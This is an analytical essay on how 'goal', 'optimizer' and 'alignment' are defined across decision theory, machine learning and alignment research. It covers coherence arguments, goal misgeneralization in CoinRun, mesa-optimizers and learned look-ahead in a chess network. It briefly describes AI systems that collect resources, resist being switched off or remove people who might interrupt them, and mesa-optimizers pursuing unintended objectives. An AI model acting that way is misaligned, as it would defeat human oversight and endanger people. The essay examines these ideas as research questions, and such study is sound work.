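Anyone who asks what a cheating model is trying to achieve assumes that it has a goal. Decision theorists, machine-learning researchers and philosophers use "goal" for three different things, and a trained system can have one of them without the others.

Decision theorists infer goals from choices. If Ann reliably takes whichever option is more likely to make her rich, they can give her a utility function that rises with money and call money her goal, whatever she may be thinking. In machine learning, a goal is usually a state or objective that the designer sets. If the designer rewards a robot for reaching its charger, the charger is the robot's goal even if the robot never learns to get there.

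Philosophers usually use "goal" to mean a mental state that guides action. Suppose Ben is walking to the library to return a book. If he is wrong about where the library is, he will go the wrong way until someone corrects him. He may also give up and go home because it is raining. Whether Ben reaches the library therefore doesn't show whether he had the goal of going there.

### Paying to go round in circles

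Many alignment researchers came to expect advanced AI systems to have goals because of what they call coherence arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a popular version in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza.

1. He pays a penny to have pineapple instead.
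2. He accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion.
3. He accepts a free swap from onion to mushroom.

He now has the slice he started with and is a penny poorer. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have left him better off in one respect and worse off in none. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a case with larger losses, in which a dean offers a professor three contracts and charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, a professor whose preferences run in a circle is back at the first contract and has lost $60, and the dean can start again.

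The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that the simple form of this argument has a serious flaw. One difficulty is that a professor who can see all three swaps coming may refuse the first, so more careful versions specify what the chooser knows about later offers.

Yudkowsky uses a hospital administrator called Robert to show what follows if someone avoids such losses. Robert has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If he succeeds, an observer can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, apart from complications about very large options. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and is never offered one in between. His choices fit prices of $510,000 and $590,000 equally well. As Yudkowsky stresses, Robert needn't have any such number in his head, just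 as Ann needn't have her utilities in hers.

A further premise in the argument about AI is that a sufficiently advanced system will not throw away things it values, or at least not in ways people could notice. We should therefore be able to describe it as maximizing expected utility. Writers who accept this often predict that the system will collect resources and resist being switched off, as we would expect of something with a goal.

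### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that the description fits everything. Take any policy at all, and let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action. Define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Over 100 steps its policy gets a total utility of 100, and any policy that departs from it gets less. Nobody would expect this robot to collect resources, so we can't infer that a system is goal-directed just because some utility function fits its behaviour.

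Shah disputed only the claim that intelligence by itself implies goal-directedness, and he treated separately the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. The philosopher Adam Bales has a related doubt. According to Riley Harris's summary of his work, knowing that a system maximizes expected utility would not be enough to predict its behavior, which depends on what the system assigns utility to.

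Ronny Fernandez replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that Shah's argument is technically sound but overlooks that if it is useful to model something as a utility maximizer, it will look goal-directed. Modelling the twitching robot this way isn't useful, because writing down its utility function requires first writing down all its twitches.

A more mathematical reply is *A simple toy coherence theorem*, which John Wentworth posted in August 2024. It holds that coherence means maximizing utility over some specified things, such as the final state of the world. Suppose a robot can move to any of three rooms every minute but always stays where it is, and only its room at midnight matters. It stays in the kitchen if it starts there, although it could reach the bedroom, and it stays in the bedroom if it starts there, although it could reach the kitchen.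 Its behaviour can be optimal only if the two rooms are equally good. The same reasoning applies to the third room, so no utility function that prefers one final room to another fits this robot. Shah's construction avoids the problem by giving utility to the steps along the way.

This shows that coherence arguments have content once we fix what the utility is about. But we still need a reason to think an advanced system will care about final states. One reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* complained that people switch between the harmless claim that a system is "representable as" a utility maximizer and the frightening claim that it is one internally. Some defenders of the coherence argument answer that training supplies the missing premise. Developers grade systems on results, often after long tasks, and a system that goes in circles will get poor grades. This seems a good reason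 to expect systems that steer towards results, but it depends mainly on how people train AI and only secondarily on the theorem.

### A preference that a dollar doesn't change

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). For about fifteen years, people had written as if some theorem proved that anyone who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losses. The "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict a person's beliefs, not their preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

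Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose someone must choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. But she may well still have no preference, in which case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

A trader could try to exploit this by offering her the album for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone for the album. If she accepts both swaps, she loses a dollar without ever acting against a preference. She can avoid this by adopting the rule that once she has turned something down, she will never choose anything she likes less than it. Having given up the egg with the dollar, she then keeps the album when offered the egg alone. Thornley proves that this rule protects her from every money pump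 of this kind and never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one.

Wentworth's reply to critics who use other notions of preference is that a system's choices still reveal preferences of some sort, and that coherence arguments apply to those. This doesn't quite answer Thornley's case. The toy theorem covers systems whose choices depend only on the time and the present state, but the owner of the album also remembers what she has turned down. If we count her memory as part of the state, an egg obtained after refusing a dollar is a different final state from the same egg without that history, and many more utility functions fit her choices. The more history we include in the outcomes, the closer we come to Shah's twitching robot.

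Thornley seems right about the theorems, but the objection doesn't settle how advanced systems will behave. A system with a few preferential gaps might still be very good at getting what it does prefer.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent whose goal differs depending on which of the three uses of "goal" is meant. The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the far right. They trained it with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, rewarding it for reaching the coin, and it learned to play well. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the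 level.

Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would have failed for lack of ability instead. When the researchers placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, the agent became much less likely to ignore it.

The reward function rewarded getting the coin throughout, so it was not at fault, unlike in the case of a robot that is rewarded for using bleach. In the training levels the coin was always at the end, so a network that sought the coin would have received the same reward as one that sought the end.

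A machine-learning researcher can report the result without mentioning what the agent wanted: the goal was the coin, the policy had a high return in training, and its return fell in the changed levels although it still moved skilfully. A decision theorist would say that the agent's choices in training fitted two utility functions equally well, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. Its choices in the changed levels count against the first. Shah's function, which rewards whatever the agent does, fits both sets of levels but can't be used to predict what the agent would do in a third.

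A philosopher might ask whether the agent wanted to go right. On Dennett's view, it did if assuming so is the best way to predict its behavior. Researchers in the other two traditions can already say that. Langosco and colleagues, for example, used Orseau's "agents and devices" calculation to define goal misgeneralization.

For a philosopher who thinks wants are inner causes, having a goal also requires something inside the network that represents where it is trying to get to and combines with its information about pits and monsters to select its moves. The test with the moved coin can't establish this. But researchers who use the other vocabularies can still investigate the claim, because they can look inside the network and change it.

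*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), by Ulisse Mini, Alex Turner and others, did this with another network from the same project. In training, the cheese this network had to find was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of internal activations, that tracked the position of the cheese, and could partly control where the network went by changing those activations. This is evidence that an inner state guides the network's movement and can misrepresent where the cheese is. It is also evidence against the network having a single goal, since what it pursued depended on the layout of the maze.

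### Two measurements of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made the inference from choices to goals into a matter of degree. They ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. To allow for imperfect pursuit, they take each level of expected utility that a policy could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice among $n$ actions, these policies have the form

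$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(s,a)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the choice depend more strongly on utility, and $U(s,a)$ is the utility to expect from action $a$ in situation $s$. The system's score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{1/n}\right],$$

averaged over what the system really does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether cheese is on its left or its right, each with probability 0.5, and it goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that predicts it best also goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so the mouse's score is

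$$0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score $\log 2$, or about 0.69. One that always went left would score 0 with respect to cheese, because it would find cheese only half the time, but 0.69 with respect to being on the left. The measure therefore captures how far a particular goal, such as reaching the cheese or being on the left, explains the mouse's behaviour, rather than whether the mouse simply has a goal.

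This deals with Shah's objection by making the choice of variables explicit. If the utility may depend on the actions themselves, Shah's function gives every predictable policy the highest possible score. If it may depend only on something further off, such as the cheese, the twitching robot scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that a system scores 0 with respect to anything its actions can't affect. In their tests on small grid worlds, the score fell as they made a policy more random. It also fell as they made the task easier, because a nearly random policy does well at an easy task, so knowing the goal does little to help predict behavior.

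However, the score depends on the levels used to measure it. In the original CoinRun levels, getting the coin and reaching the end are the same event, so the agent must score the same for both. Only levels that separate the two can show which one explains the agent's behaviour.

Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, meant something else by the term. They asked how fully a language model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. The models' tasks involved gathering information about virtual blocks, thinking about how to combine them, and carrying out a plan. The researchers tested each ability separately, used the results to predict how well the model should do on the whole task, and compared this with how well it did.

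Suppose that random choices would build a tower of 20 cm, that a model's separate abilities should allow one of 50 cm, and that it builds one of 41 cm. Its goal-directedness is then

$$\frac{41-20}{50-20} = 0.7.$$

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most scored below 1. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks. The score measures how much of its ability a model uses, so a weak model can still score high. Prompts that encouraged or discouraged the models changed scores only moderately. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

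A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. The model may have carelessly taken too few measurements, or it may have been trying to finish quickly, in which case its behaviour might score highly on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if speed is taken as the goal. Everitt worked on both papers, and Shah on the later one, so at least some researchers move between these meanings of "goal-directed" without difficulty.

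### Do language models have desires?

Shea distinguishes two approaches to agency in *Representation and Agency*. Instrumentalists base agency on patterns of behaviour, so they can ascribe beliefs and goals to a system only if it is fairly coherent. Realists look for internal representations that the system uses in its calculations, which could in principle conflict wildly. Shea argues that realists should also require coherence, because agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations consistent with one another. On this view, coherence helps to make something an agent, whereas Yudkowsky argues that a capable agent would acquire it.

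Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), applied both approaches to language models. They argued that the models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for having internal representations. They were less sure that the models have stable dispositions to act, which they considered necessary for desires and intentions. Some behaviour in games suggested such dispositions, but Goldstein and Levinstein judged the evidence inconclusive. It is hard to attribute a lasting desire to win to a model that bargains hard after one prompt and gives everything away after a slightly different one.

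David Chalmers avoids part of this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He says that a system has a "quasi-desire" for something if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that it desires that thing, and he defines "quasi-beliefs" in the same way. He leaves open whether quasi-desires are real desires. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also proposed that researchers try to keep a running log of what an AI system believes and aims at, using evidence from inside the network. That project needs philosophers to say what would count as a goal and machine-learning researchers to look for it, which would be hard if neither group could understand the other.

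### Rival predictions about a new level

"Goal" passes the test of overlapping classes. When training succeeds, the designer's goal also guides the system. In CoinRun it doesn't, and people and animals have goals that no designer set. But what a designer wants from a system doesn't contrast with what guides the system, just as a parent's hopes for a child's piano practice don't contrast with the child's wish to finish by six. Someone who misses the difference will wrongly expect the agent to go to the coin. This mistake is about the agent, and correcting it changes neither meaning of "goal".

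The three uses of "goal" would conflict if they led people to expect different behaviour in new situations. The designer's goal doesn't by itself tell us how the agent will behave, since the training may have failed. A utility function inferred from the original CoinRun levels does so only if we have some reason to choose it over the other functions that fit. Saying that something inside the agent guides it towards a place implies the most about its behaviour, for example that it will take a detour if the direct way is blocked.

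The hypotheses that actually compete are about what guides the agent. The table lists three of them and what we would expect if each were true.

| Level | The coin guides it | The end of the level guides it | It has a habit of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original level | Goes right | Goes right | Goes right |
| Coin halfway along | Goes to the coin | Runs past the coin | Runs past the coin |
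| Mirror image, with the coin and the end on the left | Goes left | Goes left | Tries to go right |

Moving the coin counts against the first hypothesis but doesn't separate the other two. A mirror-image level might separate them, although an agent that had never seen one could also fail because the images were unfamiliar. Researchers from all three traditions can state these hypotheses and agree on what would count for or against them. So the answer to the second question is yes, the claims compete, but they don't correspond one-to-one with the traditions.

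People have already tried using subscripts to distinguish senses of "goal-directed". Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agreed with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness but argued that it creates pressure in that direction. She concluded that their disagreement wasn't merely about a word, and wrote "goal-directed(Rohin)" for the property Shah had in mind. AI Impacts (2021), the research group that published her essay, used the same label elsewhere. Chalmers's "quasi-desire" serves a similar purpose for philosophers. It has to be introduced together with "quasi-belief", since beliefs and desires jointly explain action, but accepting the pair doesn't require changing what anyone means by "reward", "policy" or "utility".

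If everyone stopped using "goal", "want", "aim" and "goal-directed", Shah and Grace could still disagree about how strongly the pressure to avoid waste pushes a system towards steering the future. Others could still disagree about whether training on long tasks produces such systems, and about which feature of the training levels will guide a network in new levels. These are questions of fact. Philosophers could also accept every measurement of the CoinRun network and still dispute whether anything matters to it. This may be one of Chalmers's bedrock disputes, but, as with agency, the dispute is among philosophers. "Goal" is therefore polysemous, and much of the argument about goals is a factual disagreement about how trained systems will behave outside their training.

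## "Optimizer": training algorithm, trained model or physical process

Most people who train neural networks use "optimizer" to mean the rule that changes a network's weights during training, so they would find it odd to ask whether a trained network is an optimizer. Alignment researchers also apply the word to some trained networks, and one researcher has a closely related term that covers growing trees.

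The basic rule is stochastic gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error, or loss, on a small random batch of examples and calculates the gradient $g$, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It then moves the weights $\theta$ a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha g.$$

Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and squared gradients and uses them to set the size of that weight's step. Suppose two weights have gradients of 0.01 and 10, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1. Gradient descent moves the first weight by 0.001 and the second by 1, while Adam's first step moves both by about 0.1. When engineers say that a different optimizer made training faster, they mean that they replaced one rule for updating weights with another.

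### Search inside the system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Training algorithms qualify because they search through possible weights, and planning programs because they search through possible plans. A bottle cap does not qualify, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

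This definition doesn't quite fit the engineers' use. Adam works with gradients that another part of the program calculates, and it does the same thing whatever loss they came from. Only the whole training program, including the loss, searches for good weights according to an objective.

Most image classifiers aren't optimizers by this definition either, although training has optimized them to make few errors. But a network could in principle learn to run a planning algorithm. There would then be two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the trained network a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) They stress that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself and not a small agent inside it.

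Programmers choose the base objective, such as expected return, but they don't specify the mesa-objective, which is what the network's own search optimizes. A network that does well in training may therefore pursue a different objective in new situations. The CoinRun agent did, though its behaviour doesn't show whether it was searching.

Hubinger and colleagues wanted the distinction because they worried that an advanced network might turn out to be a powerful optimizer without its developers intending it, and that it might optimize for the wrong thing. They could not define the danger by behaviour alone, because a bottle cap, like Shah's twitching robot, perfectly achieves the objective of behaving as it does.

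In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said search matters because when a model selects from many possibilities by some criterion, much of its output depends on that criterion, which becomes a sort of objective. This is plausible, but the real worry is that a model will coherently pursue an unsafe objective, and according to a footnote in the 2019 paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

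### Counting the outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by its results, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method is to rank all the possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one that occurred. If there are $N$ outcomes and $k$ of them are at least as good, the optimization power in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{k}.$$

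Suppose Ann wants ten coins on a table to show heads. The coins have 1,024 possible arrangements. If all ten show heads, no other arrangement is as good, so the power is $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits. If nine show heads, eleven arrangements are at least as good, and the power is about 6.5 bits. With five heads it is about 0.7 bits. If Ann had wanted tails, ten heads would score 0, because every arrangement is at least as good for her.

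The score doesn't depend on how the coins came to show heads. Ann may have turned them over by hand, or thrown all ten again and again until she was lucky. Readers objected that a measure of "power" should account for the number of attempts. Another reader noted that a high score may be evidence that a particular optimizer wasn't at work. For example, if Ann always gets all ten heads when she tries, nine heads suggest that she wasn't trying.

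Yudkowsky added that we should speak of optimization only if we have no better description that leaves it out. For example, we do not need to say that a two-headed coin wants to land heads, because we can say that it always lands heads. He called this a condition on what we know rather than a physical one, since a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people mechanically without needing to regard them as optimizers.

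Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, objected to such definitions in 2018. His first example was a bottle cap, which he credited to a conversation with Abram Demski. If each of ten water molecules were equally likely to be inside or outside a bottle, a cap that kept all ten inside would score 10 bits, as Ann did with her coins. Filan accepted that Yudkowsky's extra condition excludes the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it.

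Filan's liver was a harder case. It is too complicated for a short mechanical description. If it stopped working, he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything it could do that would make him much richer. Judged by its results, the liver therefore seems to optimize his bank balance, which is absurd. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system. Such a definition would also be more useful, because people could inspect a program to learn whether it optimizes before they ran it.

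### Returning to a target after a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint also defined optimization by its effect, but chose a different effect. He called a system an "optimizing system" if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, and still does so when disturbed along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2-2)^2$. It starts with a guess of 1, where the slope is −4. With a step size of 0.001, the next guess is 1.004, and the guesses gradually approach 1.414. If someone changes the current guess to 3 while the program is running, the guesses still return to 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result if changed in this way. The program recovers from a smaller range of changes than Flint suggests, because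 a negative guess leads to −1.414 and a very large one makes the guesses diverge. Flint finds the same pattern of recovery in builders who replace a wall that somebody removed at night, and in a tree that sprouts again after losing a branch.

A ball in a valley also counts, though only weakly. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes a stronger case, because the system can then recover from more disturbances. Billiard balls don't count, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. The capped bottle doesn't count either, because the water just stays where it was, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

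Flint doesn't say whether the liver is an optimizer. He treats a person earning money and the surrounding economy as a single optimizing system, and the liver as a part that this system needs. Asking whether the liver does the optimizing is, he thinks, like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but makes it harder for someone running several programs to identify which one is causing trouble. Flint's concept of duality, the extent to which the thing doing the optimizing can be separated from the thing it works on, partly helps with this. One can separate a robot from the vase it is moving, but can't divide a tree in this way.

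### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work on mesa-optimizers, distinguishes two kinds of process. A selection process, such as training a network, can try many options and evaluate each one, and only its final choice matters. A controller, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, gets only one flight. It has to steer by its sensor readings along the way, and every turn affects which turns are possible later.

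Demski pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues had restricted themselves to selection. That sensibly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any obvious internal representation of a target. A powerful AI system might likewise steer events in a bad direction without searching through plans. A chess program both selects and controls, because it searches through imaginary games to control a real one. Demski did not offer a formal definition, and he ended the essay suspecting that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two sorts of system.

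Joar Skalse, who worked on the 2019 paper, made a similar distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. An optimizer₁ runs an algorithm that solves an optimization problem, and an optimizer₂ pushes its surroundings in a particular direction. A program that calculates the cheapest diet containing enough vitamins is only an optimizer₁, because it doesn't change what anyone eats. Skalse's example of an optimizer₂ that isn't an optimizer₁ is a simple reinforcement learner that stores a table of how well each action works in each situation. One could object that finding the best entry in a row of the table is a very small search.

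The table below applies the definitions to five systems. Some entries come from the authors themselves, such as Flint's classification of the ball and Demski's of chess programs, and the rest are this report's judgements.

| System | Everyday machine learning | Internal search | Optimization power | Optimizing system | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, together with its loss | Yes, if the aim is a low loss | Yes, with the computer running it | Selection |
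| Ball settling in a bowl | No | No | No, as mechanics describes it better | Yes, weakly | Neither |
| Liver | No | No | Apparently, which was Filan's objection | Only as part of a person | Control, for example of blood sugar |
| Chess program with tree search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the game it is playing | Both |
| Trained policy network | No | Only if it has learned to search | Yes, if it does well | With its surroundings, if it recovers from disturbances | Control |

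The two classes overlap, but neither contains the other. The ball is an optimizing system that doesn't search. A program that goes once through a list of 1,000 routes, remembering the shortest so far, does search. But if someone wipes its memory after it has passed the shortest route, it will give the wrong answer, so it is at best a poor example of an optimizing system.

### Mesa-optimizers that learn to predict

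Hubinger and colleagues illustrated mesa-optimization with planners and with humans as products of evolution. Machine-learning researchers have since used the term for something much less dramatic.

A language model can pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. If it reads that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, it may predict that 3 goes with 6. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that the network does this by running gradient descent internally as it processes the text, building a small temporary model of the sequence and improving it step by step.

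Suppose the temporary model is $y = \Phi x$ and starts with $\Phi = 0$. Its loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the two examples.

1. The slope of the loss is $1(0-2) + 2(0-4) = -10$. With a step size of 0.1, $\Phi$ becomes 1, and the prediction for 3 is 3.
2. The slope is now $1(1-2) + 2(2-4) = -5$, so $\Phi$ becomes 1.5 and the prediction rises to 4.5.
3. Further steps bring $\Phi$ towards 2 and the prediction towards 6.

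Von Oswald and colleagues showed that simplified transformers can in theory do this kind of optimization. An earlier paper from the same group, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), reports evidence that training does produce weights that implement it. Both papers take the term "mesa-optimization" from Hubinger and colleagues.

The borrowing is fair, since the process searches for good values of $\Phi$ according to a loss, and the 2019 paper had already cited networks that learned to run optimization algorithms. The change is mostly in what readers expect. A network that fits a line to numbers is an optimizer₁ that has learned to predict, and the fitting doesn't imply that it steers the world towards anything. Finding mesa-optimizers in transformers therefore doesn't mean that researchers have found planners with aims of their own.

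### Does a chess network look ahead?

Chess is a good place to look for learned planning because it is clear what planning in chess consists of. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but they removed the search and let the network choose a move from the position alone. It still played at a rating of over 2600 on Lichess.

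They used 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. In their example, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4, giving checkmate. They looked in three ways for evidence that the network considers the rook's move when it chooses the knight's.

- They took the network's internal activations for one square and replaced them with activations from a slightly altered position in which the winning move no longer worked. Doing this in the tenth layer to the square where the third move would land cut the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
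- They found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting a single number in it to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- They trained a simple probe to read the third move from the network's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

This is strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult positions. It isn't yet evidence of search as Hubinger and colleagues define it. Jenner and colleagues examined a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines, a process they say one might call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends their analysis to longer plans and alternative moves, which is closer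 to what the definition requires. To meet it, the network would also have to score the alternatives by some objective and choose accordingly.

A network that finds the only winning move among 32 legal ones scores 5 bits of optimization power, whether it looked ahead or remembered a similar position. Flint's test is also about what happens in the game, such as whether the network still wins after losing a pawn. The 2024 experiments are therefore evidence about whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, but not about whether it is an optimizer under the other definitions.

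The developers trained this version of the network by supervised learning on the results of searches that an earlier version had run, so a network can learn to look ahead by imitating a system that does.

### Two kinds of optimizer in one sentence

On the four questions, "optimizer" is a weaker candidate for incommensurability than it first appears, because its different definitions lead people to expect compatible things. The classes these definitions pick out overlap without containing one another, and the definitions contradict each other if read as definitions of the same thing. Hubinger and colleagues say that being an optimizer depends on internal structure, not behaviour. But someone who calls a chess program an optimizing system expects it to recover from a setback, while someone who says it searches expects to find candidate moves inside it, and both can be right about the same program.

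Flint raises a different difficulty because he recommends giving up the concept of an optimizer and asking only about whole systems. Kuhn counted two lexicons as incommensurable when a word is a kind term in one and not in the other, so a defender of Kuhn's theory could start with this difference. But the gap seems easy to bridge, because Flint's notion of duality lets him pick out the part of a system that does the optimizing, where there is one. A training program working on a network's weights is about as clear a case as a robot with a vase.

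Alignment researchers need at least two of these kinds at once. Saying that gradient descent might produce a mesa-optimizer treats both a training process and its product as optimizers, and the prefixes "base" and "mesa" distinguish them. Von Oswald and colleagues need the distinction even more, because they train their network by gradient descent and think it has learned to perform gradient descent itself. They call the first base-optimization and the second mesa-optimization. These terms can be used together without contradiction, whereas a Ptolemaic astronomer who added a second word for "planet" would have run into one.

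One reader objected in principle to Skalse's subscripts, arguing that every optimizer₁ is also an optimizer₂ because any computation rearranges the matter of a real computer. Skalse replied that a computer that solves problems very quickly does not steer its surroundings, while one that also tries to stop people from turning it off does, even if it is worse at solving problems. The reader then accepted the distinction as a simplification, as long as nobody took it as a guarantee of safety. Neither of them had to change the meaning of "algorithm" or "environment".

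Skalse and some of his readers disagreed about whether powerful problem-solvers will stay harmless. He had criticized a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which software looking for a solution comes up with a plan to acquire more computing power and remove people who might interrupt it. He saw no argument that software that searches well would also act on the world. The readers tried to supply one, suggesting that a program looking for faster ways to compute might find one that works by affecting things outside the computer, and that training could turn a program that only solves problems into one that steers its environment. People can argue about these claims without the word "optimizer", because they concern what programs will do.

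The same goes for whether large networks learn to search, and whether a network has to search in order to pursue a bad aim competently in new situations. Researchers also have a practical disagreement about whether to look for danger in a system's workings or in its behaviour. None of this matters to engineers choosing between Adam and plain gradient descent, because their subject is different. Among alignment researchers, "optimizer" has several related meanings, and their remaining disputes are about facts and methods.

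## "Alignment": three aims under one name

The field's name is ambiguous too. Some researchers call a language model badly aligned if it invents a citation. Others think this mistake has nothing to do with alignment, and some worry more about a model that has stopped making such mistakes. These uses developed from a common starting point within about ten years.

### From a strawberry to a chatbot

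The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote about "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, according to a timeline the researcher davidad posted in the discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted the term but dropped "value". One of its members recalls in *When was the term AI alignment coined* that the institute didn't want people to mistake teaching a machine values for the whole problem.

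The phrase "AI alignment" appeared around 2016. In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford called *The AI Alignment Problem*, which was about future machines, not products. He asked whether someone who could formally specify an arbitrarily powerful agent's preferences could get it to safely move one strawberry onto a plate.

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys her employer apples because she thinks he likes them, but he prefers oranges. She is still aligned, because she is trying to do what he wants. Telling her about his tastes would make her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, since the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. The definition also excludes precautions such as keeping an AI in a secure box, which would limit the harm from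 bad motives without improving them.

Christiano called this definition "extremely imprecise" and didn't know how to apply "motive" to an AI system. He thought it would be a mistake to equate a system's motives with the objective its developers optimized it for, and made the same comparison with evolution that Turner later made. His "alignment" therefore has the same difficulties as "goal". He also used the word more broadly in the undated funding note *AI alignment topics*, to mean building AI systems that robustly advance human interests. In December 2018, Carroll found no single accepted definition of the term (*Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*).

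Other writers applied the word to behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asks how to create agents that behave in accordance with their user's intentions, which the assistant with the apples does not do. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), distinguished between aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. He thought the main task was to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

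In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned, or trained further, using people's judgements of its answers. They wrote that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and summed this up as "these models are not aligned with their users". In this sense, an untruthful answer is a failure of alignment even if the model is trying to help. Christiano, a co-author, was by then using the more specific term "intent alignment" for his own notion, as he did on AXRP in 2021.

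### What is aligned, and with what?

In their International Conference on Machine Learning paper *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) point out that alignment is a relation between two things. Anyone who speaks of AI alignment should therefore be able to say what has to be aligned and what properties it must have. The paper identifies three main sets of answers.

- Task reliability: an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. What has to be aligned is behaviour that people can measure locally, and the standard is what the developers intend.
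- Social judiciousness: an AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society. What has to be aligned is the system together with its social setting, and the standard comes from outside.
- Takeover avoidance: an AI is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. What has to be aligned is the optimization target of future systems that match or exceed human intelligence.

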